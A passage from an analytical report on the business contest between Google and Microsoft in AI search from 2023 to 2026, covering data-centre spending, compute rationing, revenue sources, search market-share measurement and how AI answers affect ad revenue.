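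Autocomplete is also a small part of search, and the experiment did not measure whether anyone switched to another app. Allcott and colleagues did estimate market shares, and found that sharing Google's data would barely change them. Both studies concern people who choose which suggestions or links to click. Neither tested a chatbot, which better search results might help much more.

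## 2023 to 2026: The money spent on computing capacity

A competitor that gets Google's data still needs computers to turn it into answers. Microsoft and Alphabet have both spent heavily on computers since 2023. Their accounts indicate that both could afford to compete, yet Microsoft gained little in search, so spending alone does not seem to explain who won.

### What the two companies spent

Capital expenditure is spending on assets that last for years. Microsoft and Alphabet now spend most of theirs on data centres and the chips inside them. The table gives the cash each company paid for such assets, taken from its annual and quarterly reports. Alphabet's financial year ends in December and Microsoft's in June.

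| Period | Alphabet | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $31.5 billion | $23.9 billion |
| 2023 | $32.3 billion | $28.1 billion |
| 2024 | $52.5 billion | $44.5 billion |
| 2025 | $91.4 billion | $64.6 billion |
| 2026 | $195–205 billion (forecast) | $116 billion |
| July to September 2026 | $51.4 billion | $39.4 billion |

Microsoft usually quotes a higher figure because it includes finance leases, long rentals that accountants treat as purchases. Including these leases, it spent $145.3 billion in the year to June 2026. Rijo (2026) reports in *Microsoft's search and ad sales, now with LinkedIn, gain 10% to $6.6bn* that Microsoft spent $45.2 billion in the next quarter. Alphabet spent $51.4 billion in the same quarter, more than double the $24 billion of a year earlier, according to TechSpot's *Alphabet shares plunge over 10%* (2026).

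Alphabet's capital spending hardly rose in 2023, the year it rushed out Bard. The steep increases came later, as cloud customers began asking for more computing than Google could supply. This timing doesn't suggest that Bing caused the increases, though it is weak evidence because chips ordered in 2023 took months to arrive.

Part of the increase in spending went to higher prices rather than more computing capacity. Microsoft planned to spend $190 billion in calendar 2026, about $25 billion of it because of higher component prices, according to Huamani (2026) in *Microsoft beats Wall Street expectations with $90B in revenue*.

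### Leases, depreciation and cash

In July 2026 Microsoft lowered its capital expenditure forecast for the calendar year from $190 billion to about $175 billion without changing what it planned to build. It had raised its estimate of how long its data centres would last from 15 years to 25. Accountants generally treat a lease as a purchase if it covers most of a building's life. A 15-year lease covers all of a 15-year life but only 60% of a 25-year one, so many future leases will count as ordinary rent. Microsoft leaves ordinary rent out of capital expenditure, and this will make its spending look smaller than it is.

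Both companies have also committed to large amounts of spending that neither total includes yet. At the end of September 2026, Microsoft had signed $364.6 billion of leases, mainly for data centres, that had not yet started. Alphabet had $130.5 billion of such leases and another $924.4 billion of purchase commitments (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). These purchases include chips, servers and electricity, but also video rights, so not all of them are for AI. Alphabet had also guaranteed $98.5 billion for other companies' data centres and power equipment, which it must pay if those companies can't.

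Capital expenditure reduces profit gradually, through depreciation. If a company buys $6 billion of servers and expects them to last six years, it records a cost of $1 billion a year for six years. Alphabet's depreciation rose 38% in 2025, from $15.3 billion to $21.1 billion, while its capital expenditure rose 74%. Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026) puts servers at about 60% of that year's capital expenditure. If the proportion is the same in 2026, the servers Alphabet buys that year will add about $20 billion a year to its costs until they wear out, almost as much as its total depreciation in 2025.

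Free cash flow is the cash a business generates minus what it pays for property and equipment. It falls sooner than profit when spending rises, because it subtracts the full price at once. Alphabet's was $73.3 billion in 2025 but minus $9.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026, the second negative quarter in a row. Alphabet's filing records a $5.2 billion payment of a European fine. Even if all of that payment fell in the third quarter, free cash flow without it would still have been about minus $4 billion.

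Microsoft's free cash flow stayed positive, at $18.6 billion in the same quarter, according to AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings*, a summary of the company's call with investors. But Microsoft rents more of its capacity and will pay that rent over many years.

### Why search has no bill of its own

Neither company publishes what it spends on computing for search, and a precise figure may not exist. Anat Ashkenazi, Alphabet's chief financial officer, named four uses for the 2026 budget: training new models at Google DeepMind, improving search and advertising at Google Services, providing capacity to cloud customers, and supporting smaller ventures such as the self-driving car company Waymo. The same chip can serve any of these uses at different hours. Microsoft calls its servers a "fungible fleet", meaning it can move them from one job to another.

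Several products can share a cost. Suppose Google spends $1 billion training a Gemini model, then uses it in AI Overviews, the Gemini app and its cloud service. An accountant could reasonably charge search a third of the cost, or a share based on how many answers each product gives. But if Google closed AI Overviews, it would save none of the $1 billion, because the other two products would still need the model.

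Answering half of all Google queries with AI would cost an estimated $0.9 billion to $4.5 billion a year, based on the 2023 analysts' figures and adjusted for Google's 90% cut in the cost of an answer. That is 4–21% of Alphabet's depreciation in 2025. The comparison is rough because an answer also uses electricity, but it suggests that most of Alphabet's new capacity was for purposes other than answering queries.

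### The case that deep pockets decided the contest

One argument is that AI search favors rich companies because it is expensive to enter. A serious competitor needs a web index, a good language model and enough chips to serve millions of people before it earns anything, and very few companies can pay for that. A rich company can give answers away while they are expensive to produce and wait for the cost to fall, as Google did between 2023 and 2024. It can also pay to be the default search engine, which OpenAI couldn't afford to do.

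The cost of computing capacity helps explain why small search engines didn't win, but not why Google beat Microsoft. Microsoft's operating income in the year to June 2026 was more than $155 billion, about ten times Bing's revenue. Microsoft also had early access to OpenAI's best models and was willing to lose billions of dollars a year to become Apple's default search engine. Bing's share of searches rose only from about 3% to about 4%, and it should have risen much more if the size of a company's budget decided the outcome.

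ChatGPT is harder to fit to the argument, because OpenAI had far less money than Microsoft or Google and attracted more chatbot users than either. But it reached that size on Microsoft's computers and with Microsoft's money, so a supporter of the argument can say that ChatGPT also had a wealthy backer. OpenAI did grow without a search business to protect or default placement to buy.

Payments for default placement probably mattered more than any other spending, since changing the default moved more searches than anything else Allcott and colleagues simulated. Google made these payments every year from its search revenue, separately from its spending on data centres.

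### Short of space and power

Microsoft could raise its spending faster than it could add working capacity. In October 2025 Hood said the company had been "short the space or the power" to install chips for the past few years, and not really short of the chips themselves, according to CRN Asia's *Microsoft Q1 earnings*. A few months earlier she had expected the shortage to ease in the coming financial year. Now she said, "We know we're behind," according to Directions on Microsoft (2025), a firm that analyses the company.

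Microsoft opened 88 data centres in the year to June 2026 and doubled its capacity in two years, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026). Demand still exceeded supply that October. Google also had a shortage, and Pichai told investors in February 2026 that he expected it to last all year because Google's supply depended on what it had built in earlier years.

On Microsoft's call with investors in January 2026, Hood described how the company rationed its limited computing capacity. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in its office software, and GitHub Copilot, which writes code, came first, followed by the company's own researchers. Azure, the cloud business that rents computing to customers including OpenAI, got what was left. Converge Digest, reporting on the previous quarter, also said Microsoft gave priority to Microsoft 365 Copilot, GitHub and security products.

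Neither list mentions Bing. Microsoft may still have given Bing all the capacity it needed, since that amount may be too small to mention on an investor call. But the lists show where Microsoft expected computing capacity, its scarcest resource, to earn the most, three years after Nadella had called search his priority.

The rationing cost Azure revenue. Hood said that if all the graphics chips Microsoft had switched on in the previous two quarters had gone to Azure, its growth would have been over 40% instead of the 39% it reported. By September 2026, each percentage point of growth was worth about $0.2 billion a quarter. "Over 40%" is only a minimum, so the loss may have been several times that amount.

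Keith Weiss of Morgan Stanley, who had asked about the cost of AI answers in 2023, now asked what investors were getting for the money. Nadella answered that "we don't want to maximize just one business of ours". He argued that a new Copilot customer could be worth as much over time as a new Azure customer, and that computing for researchers was also an investment. His argument is reasonable, but investors can't check it because Microsoft doesn't publish the profit from each of these uses.

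### What each use brought in

The revenue figures are public, and they put Bing a long way down the list.

| Source of revenue | Amount | Average per quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Bing and Microsoft's other search advertising, year to June 2026 | $15.18 billion | $3.8 billion |
| OpenAI, year to June 2026 | $24.1 billion | $6.0 billion |
| OpenAI, July to September 2026 | $10.0 billion | $10.0 billion |
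| Azure, July to September 2026 | $33.2 billion | $33.2 billion |
| Anthropic's minimum commitment, November 2026 to May 2033 | $44.9 billion | $1.7 billion |

The rows overlap, because much of what OpenAI pays is for Azure. Still, OpenAI alone brought Microsoft more than two and a half times as much in that quarter as search advertising had been bringing in. That was about 11% of Microsoft's revenue, and more than the company made from Xbox or from Windows licences and Surface computers (Bishop, 2026, *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*). Azure's quarterly revenue grew 48% in a year, an increase of almost $11 billion (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*). Microsoft's annual search advertising revenue had grown by $3.6 billion since 2022.

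Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, must pay Microsoft $44.9 billion whether or not it uses the computing capacity (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft's cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*). Microsoft now rents computers to two companies whose chatbots compete with Copilot, and has guaranteed income from one of them until 2033.

Microsoft's revenue is a poor guide to its profit from OpenAI or search advertising. Prior (2026), in *Microsoft Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*, points out that Microsoft doesn't disclose what it earns on OpenAI's business after costs. The $24.1 billion includes OpenAI's payments of a share of its own revenue, which cost Microsoft almost nothing to receive, and payments for computing, which is expensive to provide. The gross margin of Microsoft's cloud business fell to 66% in the September quarter as Azure became a larger part of it. Search advertising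 also has costs, mainly traffic acquisition cost (TAC), and Microsoft doesn't publish its profit from that business either.

OpenAI's business also carries a risk for Microsoft that Bing's doesn't, because it comes from a single customer. *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026), published in August, took the figure in its title from an analysis of Microsoft's filings. The figure is plausible, since Microsoft said in April that its AI business was earning at a rate of $37 billion a year, and OpenAI's $24.1 billion for the year to June would be 65% of that. In January, OpenAI accounted for about 45% of the $625 billion that business customers had contracted to pay Microsoft, or some $280 billion. Bing would need more than 18 years to take in as much.

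Microsoft invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI, and some of that money comes back because OpenAI spends heavily on renting Microsoft's computers. By the autumn of 2026, however, OpenAI was paying Microsoft that much every four months, so most of those payments must now come from OpenAI's customers and other investors.

### Sunk cost and opportunity cost

Much of what Microsoft spent on the new Bing, including the engineers' time and the advertising, was a sunk cost within months, meaning that the company couldn't get it back. But Microsoft could use the chips for other products, as Hood had said on launch day, and when Bing won few users it could use them for Copilot or OpenAI. It therefore risked much less on search than the size of its data centres suggests.

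Microsoft had been paying for Bing's index for years before it gave the index a second use by selling web results to OpenAI.

Microsoft will owe most of its $364.6 billion in signed leases even if demand for AI collapses, unless it can find other tenants. Hood responded to this worry by saying that customers had already contracted for most of the graphics chips Microsoft was buying, for most of the chips' useful lives. Those contracts protect Microsoft against falling demand only as long as the customers can pay.

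The cost to Microsoft of an AI answer includes opportunity cost, the income it gives up by not putting the computing capacity to its next best use. In the worked example of the margin asymmetry argument, an AI answer added 0.4 cents to the cost of a query, and the challenger had to win 0.4% of the leader's queries to break even. That example counted only the cost of providing the computing. If a cloud customer would have paid twice as much for the same computing, an answer really cost Microsoft 0.8 cents, and the challenger had to win 0.8% of the leader's queries. Bing gained about 0.4 percentage points of worldwide searches in 2023, so in that case a launch that seemed roughly to pay for itself would have lost money.

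The factor of two is an assumption, and the effect shrank as answers got cheaper. If an answer costs a tenth as much and cloud customers still pay double, the challenger breaks even at less than 0.1% of the leader's queries. By 2025, Bing's answers probably used too little computing to matter to Azure. Training a new model or serving millions of Copilot users took far more.

Google faces the same trade-off on a larger scale, because it can't rent out the chips it uses for AI Overviews. Its cloud revenue more than doubled to $30.71 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and customers wanted more capacity than it could supply. Google can justify using chips for search more easily than Microsoft could, because AI Overviews protect a search business that took in over $60 billion that quarter.

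### What search alone could justify

Microsoft's capital expenditure in the year to June 2026, including finance leases, was nearly ten times its search advertising revenue for the same year. A data centre earns money for many years, so a fairer test is how large an investment Bing's extra income since 2022 could repay.

If AI brought in all of the $3.6 billion a year that Microsoft's search advertising has gained since 2022, and half of it remained after traffic acquisition costs and running costs, Microsoft would earn an extra $1.8 billion a year. Over the roughly six-year life of a server, that income would justify an investment of about $8 billion at a 10% return. Microsoft spent that much every 16 days in the September quarter of 2026. Even if the whole $3.6 billion were profit, it would justify only about a month of spending at that rate.

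These assumptions favour Bing, because the search advertising market grew anyway and some of the increase came from partner websites. The same reasoning can be applied to the gain Microsoft was aiming for instead of the one it got. Microsoft expected $2 billion a year from each percentage point of the search advertising market, so ten points would bring in $20 billion a year and justify about $44 billion of spending. Nobody forecast a gain that large in 2023, and it would have paid for one quarter of Microsoft's current spending.

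| What Microsoft might gain in search | Extra revenue a year | Investment it would justify |
|---|---|---|
| The actual increase since 2022, half of it profit | $3.6 billion | $8 billion |
| The actual increase, all of it profit | $3.6 billion | $16 billion |
| Ten points of the search advertising market, half profit | $20 billion | $44 billion |

By contrast, if AI answers kept Google from losing a tenth of its search revenue, they would protect about $25 billion a year, or about $20 billion after traffic acquisition costs at Alphabet's average rate. That would justify an investment of about $88 billion, close to Alphabet's total capital spending in 2025. Nobody knows whether Google would have lost a tenth without AI answers, and it could provide those answers for a small part of that money. But Google had reason to spend tens of billions of dollars because of search, whereas most of Microsoft's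 spending makes sense only if Azure, Copilot and OpenAI pay for it.

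## The market at the end of 2026

Bing has a larger share of web search than before Microsoft added a language model, but Google's search revenue has grown faster than Microsoft's. Estimates of Bing's gain vary by source and method.

### How outsiders measure search share

Google and Microsoft publish little about how many searches their engines handle, so outside firms estimate market share. StatCounter, which has the best-known figures, records which search engine sent each visitor to the websites that carry its code. An engine's market share is its percentage of these visits.

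This method misses every search that ends without a click, and AI answers have made those more common. Agarwal and Sen's experiment suggested that Google's AI Overviews cut clicks from Google to outside websites by about 15%. In 2022, StatCounter put Google's share at 92.1% and Bing's at 3.2%. A 15% fall in Google's clicks alone would have lowered its share to 90.8% and raised Bing's to 3.7%, without anyone switching engines. The distortion is probably smaller, because Bing also answers questions on its own page and the experiment covered only Americans on computers.

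Comscore's panel of American households avoids this problem because it records searches whether or not they lead to a click, but the panel may not represent the public.

Comscore and StatCounter give different figures for how Bing's and Google's market shares have changed since early 2023. Jordi Ribas, Microsoft's head of search, posted both sets in mid-2025. MediaPost's *Microsoft Bing Market Share Grows As Google's Slightly Declines* reports that Bing had gained 2.1 percentage points and Google had lost 1.2 in Comscore's American figures, while Bing had gained 3.4 and Google had lost 6.1 in StatCounter's worldwide figures. But StatCounter's worldwide series for all devices shows Bing rising by only about one point in that period, so Ribas was probably quoting its desktop series.

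Bing has a much larger share of search on desktop computers than on phones, so its overall share rises when desktops account for more web traffic, even if nobody changes search engine. StatCounter put desktops at 39.4% of worldwide traffic in 2022 and 45.9% in the first nine months of 2026.

The two effects can be roughly separated by assuming that Bing has 0.5% of searches on phones and tablets. StatCounter's totals then imply that its desktop share rose from about 7.4% in 2022 to 10% in 2026. If desktops had kept their 2022 share of traffic, Bing's overall share in 2026 would be about 4.2% instead of 4.85%. The 0.5% assumption also gives a desktop gain of about 3 points between 2023 and 2025, close to the 3.4 that Ribas quoted.

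The search shares for Google and Bing don't include chatbots. OpenAI says ChatGPT has a fifth of Google's search volume. If so, adding it to StatCounter's 2026 figures would leave Google with about 77% and Bing with 4%. The lowest estimate from 2025 put ChatGPT at 4% of Google's volume, which would leave Google with 87%.

### Shares from 2022 to September 2026

The table gives yearly averages of StatCounter's monthly figures for all devices, as compiled in *Search Engine Market Share Statistics (2010 to 2026)* (2026).

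| Year | Google, world | Bing, world | Google, US | Bing, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 92.08% | 3.20% | 87.21% | 6.91% |
| 2023 | 92.36% | 2.98% | 88.57% | 6.64% |
| 2024 | 90.65% | 3.75% | 87.72% | 7.38% |
| 2025 | 89.92% | 4.03% | 86.10% | 7.98% |
| 2026, January to September | 90.42% | 4.85% | 85.39% | 9.53% |

In September 2026 Google had 89.94% worldwide and Bing had 5.29%, Bing's best month in StatCounter's records.

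Bing's average share rose from 2.58% in 2021 to 3.20% in 2022, before Microsoft added the language model, then fell in 2023, the year Bing Chat launched. Ribas wrote in 2025 that Bing and Microsoft's Edge browser had gained share for four years in a row, so by his account too, the rise began before Bing Chat.

Some of Bing's gain came from search engines other than Google. Between 2025 and 2026, Bing's and Google's worldwide shares both rose, while that of the Russian search engine Yandex fell from 2.22% to 1.20%. In the United States, Yahoo and DuckDuckGo, which both buy search results from Microsoft, lost about one point between them from 2022 to 2026. Bing gained 2.6 points over the same period, so the combined share of the three rose by 1.6 points, from 12.4% to 14.0%.

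Bing's American share in 2026 was its highest since 2014, when it had 9.90%.

### What search earned

Microsoft's search advertising revenue was $15.18 billion in the year to June 2026, up from $13.88 billion the year before, according to Rijo. That is up 9% in one year and 31% since financial year 2022. Google's "Search & other" revenue was $63.35 billion in the three months to September 2026 (Xinhua, *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income*, 2026). Four such quarters would total about $253 billion, 56% more than in 2022.

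Microsoft's search revenue has gone from about one fourteenth of Google's to about one seventeenth, while Bing's share of visits from search engines has risen by half. StatCounter's method may exaggerate Bing's gain in users. Microsoft may also have won searches that earn little, or Google may have got better at earning money from the searches it kept. Neither company publishes revenue per query, so outsiders can't tell how much each of these contributed.

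Quarterly growth rates support the same conclusion. In the next table, Microsoft's figures are for revenue after traffic acquisition cost (TAC) and come from Schwartz (2026), *Microsoft Bing Ads Revenue Up 12%*, while Google's are for revenue before TAC. Google's figure for the third quarter of 2025 comes from Slashdot's *Google Struggling to Make AI Mode Searches Pay* (2026), which quotes The Register at length. Pichai announced the next quarter's figure in *Q4 earnings call*, and Alphabet reported the others during 2026.

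| Quarter | Google, growth on a year earlier | Microsoft, growth on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2025 | 14.5% | 16% |
| October to December 2025 | 17% | 10% |
| January to March 2026 | 19% | 12% |
| April to June 2026 | 17% | 10% |
| July to September 2026 | 12% | 12%, including LinkedIn |

Google grew faster than Microsoft in each of the three quarters before the last one. Microsoft appears to have caught up in the last quarter, but it had changed what it counts.

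### How LinkedIn entered the search figures

In September 2026 Microsoft reorganised its accounts into two divisions. The new "Search and advertising" line combines Bing, Edge and the MSN news site with LinkedIn's advertising and Premium subscriptions. Its revenue was $6.55 billion in the September quarter, up 10% before subtracting traffic acquisition costs (TAC). Microsoft no longer publishes a growth rate for search advertising alone.

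On the new basis, the line would have been $24.84 billion in the year to June 2026. Rijo calculates that about $9.66 billion of this had moved in from elsewhere, so Bing and Microsoft's other search advertising make up about 61% of the total. The line's published 10% growth in the September quarter would mean that search grew by about 13% if the LinkedIn part grew by 5%, but by only about 7% if LinkedIn grew by 15%.

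Schwartz describes growth as two points higher by comparing the new 12% with the previous quarter's 10%, which used the old definition. When Microsoft recalculated its four previous quarters on the new basis, growth was higher than first reported in three of them, so the apparent improvement may have come from LinkedIn.

Microsoft's new reporting structure merged two advertising businesses, which removed the best public measure of whether AI was bringing Bing more money. The change came after four quarters in which search advertising grew more slowly than its 21% rate in mid-2025. Microsoft may have had ordinary reasons for combining the two businesses, and the new structure also split up LinkedIn, whose total revenue is no longer reported.

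### Why Google's growth slowed

Alphabet announced its results for the September quarter on October 28, 2026, and its shares fell more than 10% in after-hours trading. Search revenue grew 12%, down from 17% the quarter before, although Pichai said queries were growing at their fastest rate in five years.

Google's Philipp Schindler attributed the slowdown partly to AI Mode earning less per query than the ordinary results page. According to TechSpot's *Alphabet shares plunge over 10% as Google's AI search struggles* (2026), he also named currency movements and changes in advertisers' spending. He did not say how much less AI Mode earns or how much each factor contributed to the slowdown.

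Alphabet's quarterly filing splits growth into the number of paid clicks and the price of each. Rijo reports that paid clicks on Google's own sites rose 8% in the September quarter and 11% over the first nine months of the year, while the average price per click rose 4% in both periods. Paid clicks must therefore have grown by about 12–13% in the first half. Price growth held steady, so nearly all of the slowdown was in the number of clicks.

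Currency is therefore unlikely to be the main cause. A stronger dollar reduces what a click in euros or yen is worth in Alphabet's accounts, but it doesn't directly change how many people click. Currency could still have kept the price increase to 4% when it would otherwise have been larger.

AI Mode fits the figures better. People made more searches, but ad clicks grew more slowly, as one would expect if more searches took place on a page with fewer ads. Cautious advertisers could produce the same pattern by bidding on fewer search terms. The click count also includes clicks outside web search, which are unrelated to AI Mode.

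The five-point slowdown amounted to about $2.8 billion in the quarter. For AI Mode to account for all of it, Google would have had to lose, for example, 3 cents on each of a billion queries a day. A loss on that scale is possible, since AI Mode had passed 1 billion monthly users by July, but a large share of them would have had to use it every day for searches that had previously brought in good revenue.

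### When a lower-earning page costs money

Schindler argued that AI Mode would pay off because most of its queries are incremental, meaning people would not have made them otherwise. Many are also "upper funnel", an advertising term for questions people ask before they have decided what to buy. For example, someone might ask AI Mode whether a small flat needs a dishwasher, then search for a particular model a month later.

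To test the first argument, suppose people make 1,000 ordinary searches that earn Google 3 cents each, or $30 in total. Google then adds a conversational page that earns 1 cent per query, and people make 100 queries there. Some of these replace ordinary searches and the rest are additional.

| Incremental queries among the 100 | Total queries | Total revenue | Change in revenue | Revenue per query |
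|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | $28.00 | −6.7% | 2.80 cents |
| 60 | 1,060 | $29.80 | −0.7% | 2.81 cents |
| All 100 | 1,100 | $31.00 | +3.3% | 2.82 cents |

If none of the 100 queries are incremental, Google loses 2 cents on each. If all of them are, Google gains $1. Revenue per query falls by about 6% in every case, so investors can't tell from that drop whether the new page is losing money.

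In the middle row most of the queries are incremental and Google still loses a little. If a is what a query on the new page earns, as a fraction of what an ordinary search earns, and i is the share of its queries that are incremental, the page adds revenue only if

i > 1 − a

Here a is one third, meaning AI Mode earns a third as much as ordinary search, so more than two thirds of its queries have to be incremental. If AI Mode earned half as much, Schindler's "majority" would be just enough. If it earned a tenth as much, more than 90% of the queries would have to be incremental.

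How Google counts a conversation also matters. A person who used to search once for "best walking boots" may now ask AI Mode four questions. Three of the four count as incremental, even though the person has moved entirely to AI Mode. At 0.5 cents a question, Google earns 2 cents from that person instead of the 3 cents it earned from the single search.

The example may overstate Google's lost revenue for two reasons. The searches that move to AI Mode may have earned less than average, as the queries that trigger AI Overviews did in Agarwal and Sen's data. Questions people ask early in deciding what to buy may also lead to an ordinary search later, with an ad that earns the full price. However, the example leaves out inference cost, which is probably higher for AI Mode than for any other part of Google's search engine.

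Google showed ads in AI Mode only in the United States until around the time of the October results, when it extended them to other countries. If the main problem was that most AI Mode users saw no ads, the gap should narrow within a few quarters.

### Advertisements in Bing's AI answers

Microsoft is trying to earn money from the same kind of page. In November 2026 it confirmed that it places ads beside Bing's own AI Overviews, written answers that share a name with Google's. Schwartz had noticed the ads about three weeks earlier (*Microsoft Ads In AI Overviews on Bing*, 2026). In Microsoft's example, someone asks about a trip to Snowdonia National Park in Wales and gets a sample itinerary with a hotel ad next to it.

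Microsoft already had ads in Copilot and describes ads beside the AI answers on Bing's main results page as the next step. Google had put ads in its AI Overviews two years earlier, in October 2024, although Microsoft began the AI search contest. The delay cost Microsoft less than it would have cost Google, because Bing has far fewer searches to earn money from.

To attract advertisers, Microsoft says its own data show a 21% increase in purchases after people interact with Copilot. If 5 out of 100 shoppers would normally buy something, about 6 would after using Copilot. But people who discuss a purchase with a chatbot are probably more serious about buying, and Schwartz, reporting on the announcement, does not mention any adjustment for this.

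The ads are too new to have affected the September figures. Their effect will also be hard to see in later results, because Microsoft will report any income from the ads in the line that includes LinkedIn.

### Prediction one: Bing would take share from Google

In February 2023 Microsoft's Phil Ockenden told investors that each point of the search advertising market was worth $2 billion in revenue. Bing's share of visits from search engines has since risen by 1.65 points in the yearly averages, and its search revenue has risen by $3.6 billion. Ockenden meant a point of advertisers' spending, so these increases don't confirm his estimate, although they nearly match it. Microsoft has probably lost share of that spending, since Google's search revenue grew by 56% over roughly the same period and Microsoft's by 31%.

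Nadella's modest version of the prediction, "a few users and a little bit more gross margin", has held up better. Bing has more users, though the gain is smaller after allowing for distortions in StatCounter's data. The shift towards desktop traffic and the loss of clicks to Google's AI answers could together explain up to about two thirds of the 1.65-point gain. Whether Bing's profit margin rose is unknown.

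### Prediction two: the profit margin of search would fall

The evidence up to 2025 was against Nadella's prediction that the gross margin of search would "drop forever". The operating margin of Google Services had risen, and inference cost had been a short-lived problem, as John Hennessy of Alphabet had predicted.

The evidence for 2026 is less reassuring for Google. Telecompaper's *Google net profit falls in Q3 as AI costs mount* reports that Alphabet's operating margin improved to 32% in the September quarter, but most of the improvement came from the cloud business, whose profit rose from $3.59 billion to $11.12 billion in a year, according to Xinhua. The rest of Alphabet made about $29.5 billion, up 7% from $27.6 billion, while its revenue rose 11%.

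Excluding European fines, which distort both years, Alphabet's margin outside the cloud fell from about 36% to about 31%. That figure covers YouTube, Waymo and research on AI models as well as search, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the fall came from search. If search did contribute, Nadella may turn out to be partly right, though for a reason he did not stress. The 2023 calculations concerned the cost of computing an answer, which fell by more than 90%. In 2026, Google reported that its new page earns less advertising revenue per query, a problem closer to Arrow's replacement effect.

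Nadella was talking about gross margin, which neither company publishes for search. Google's operating margin would not show a fall in gross margin if the company had cut salaries or research to offset it.

### Prediction three: Google's search business would decline

By the end of 2026, Google was earning about $90 billion a year more from search than in 2022, and it still had about 90% of the worldwide market. The strongest warnings in 2023, that AI would make Google's search business very unprofitable or destroy its most valuable part, have so far been wrong.

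Some people read the October results as the start of a decline. Landymore (2026), in *Google's Embrace of AI Is Backfiring Spectacularly*, argues that users who get an answer at the top of the page no longer scroll down to the ads. He cites a New York Times report that search advertising had fallen below half of Alphabet's revenue for the first time. The report also quoted a marketer who had cut one client's monthly spending on search ads from $2,000 to $500.

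Search's fall from 55% of Alphabet's revenue to just under 50% in a year is weak evidence for Landymore's view, because it happened as a result of cloud revenue doubling. If cloud revenue had not grown, search would have made up about 57%. The marketer's client is one small business, and paid clicks rose 8% across all advertisers. The better evidence for Landymore's view is that clicks grew more slowly while query growth sped up. One quarter of slower click growth could be the beginning of a decline, or a temporary dip while Google adds ads to AI Mode.

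### What cannot be known without a counterfactual

All three verdicts compare 2026 with 2022. Judging the effect of AI would require comparing the 2026 market with what it would have been if Microsoft had never put a language model into Bing. Nobody can observe that, and reasonable guesses about it lead to opposite conclusions.

Bing's worldwide share illustrates the problem. The next table projects it in three ways from StatCounter's figures up to 2022 and compares each projection with the actual share of 4.85%.

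| Assumption about Bing without AI | Bing's share in 2026 | Gain that AI would explain |
|---|---|---|
| It stays at its 2022 level | 3.2% | +1.65 points |
| It keeps rising at its average rate for 2019–2022 | 4.2% | +0.6 points |
| It keeps rising as fast as it did from 2021 to 2022 | 5.7% | −0.8 points |

The last row would mean that AI had hurt Bing, but it assumes that Bing would have repeated one good year four times in a row. The first row leaves out a rise that was already under way. The middle row is more plausible than either, but three years of small changes are a poor basis for a forecast.

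Microsoft's effect on Google is even harder to judge. ChatGPT had already alarmed Google's managers before the new Bing came out, so Google would probably have added AI answers to search without pressure from Microsoft, though perhaps later or more carefully. Without AI Mode, Google's search revenue in 2026 might have been higher, or it might have been lower because more people would have left for ChatGPT.

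Google and Microsoft can answer some of these questions with experiments. Google could withhold AI Mode from a random group of users for a year and compare their searches and ad clicks with other users', and Microsoft could do the same with Bing's AI answers. Such tests would measure how AI answers affect people who already use the search engine, but they would miss anyone who tried Bing because of the news in February 2023. They also could not show what Google would have released, or when, if Microsoft had not added AI to Bing.
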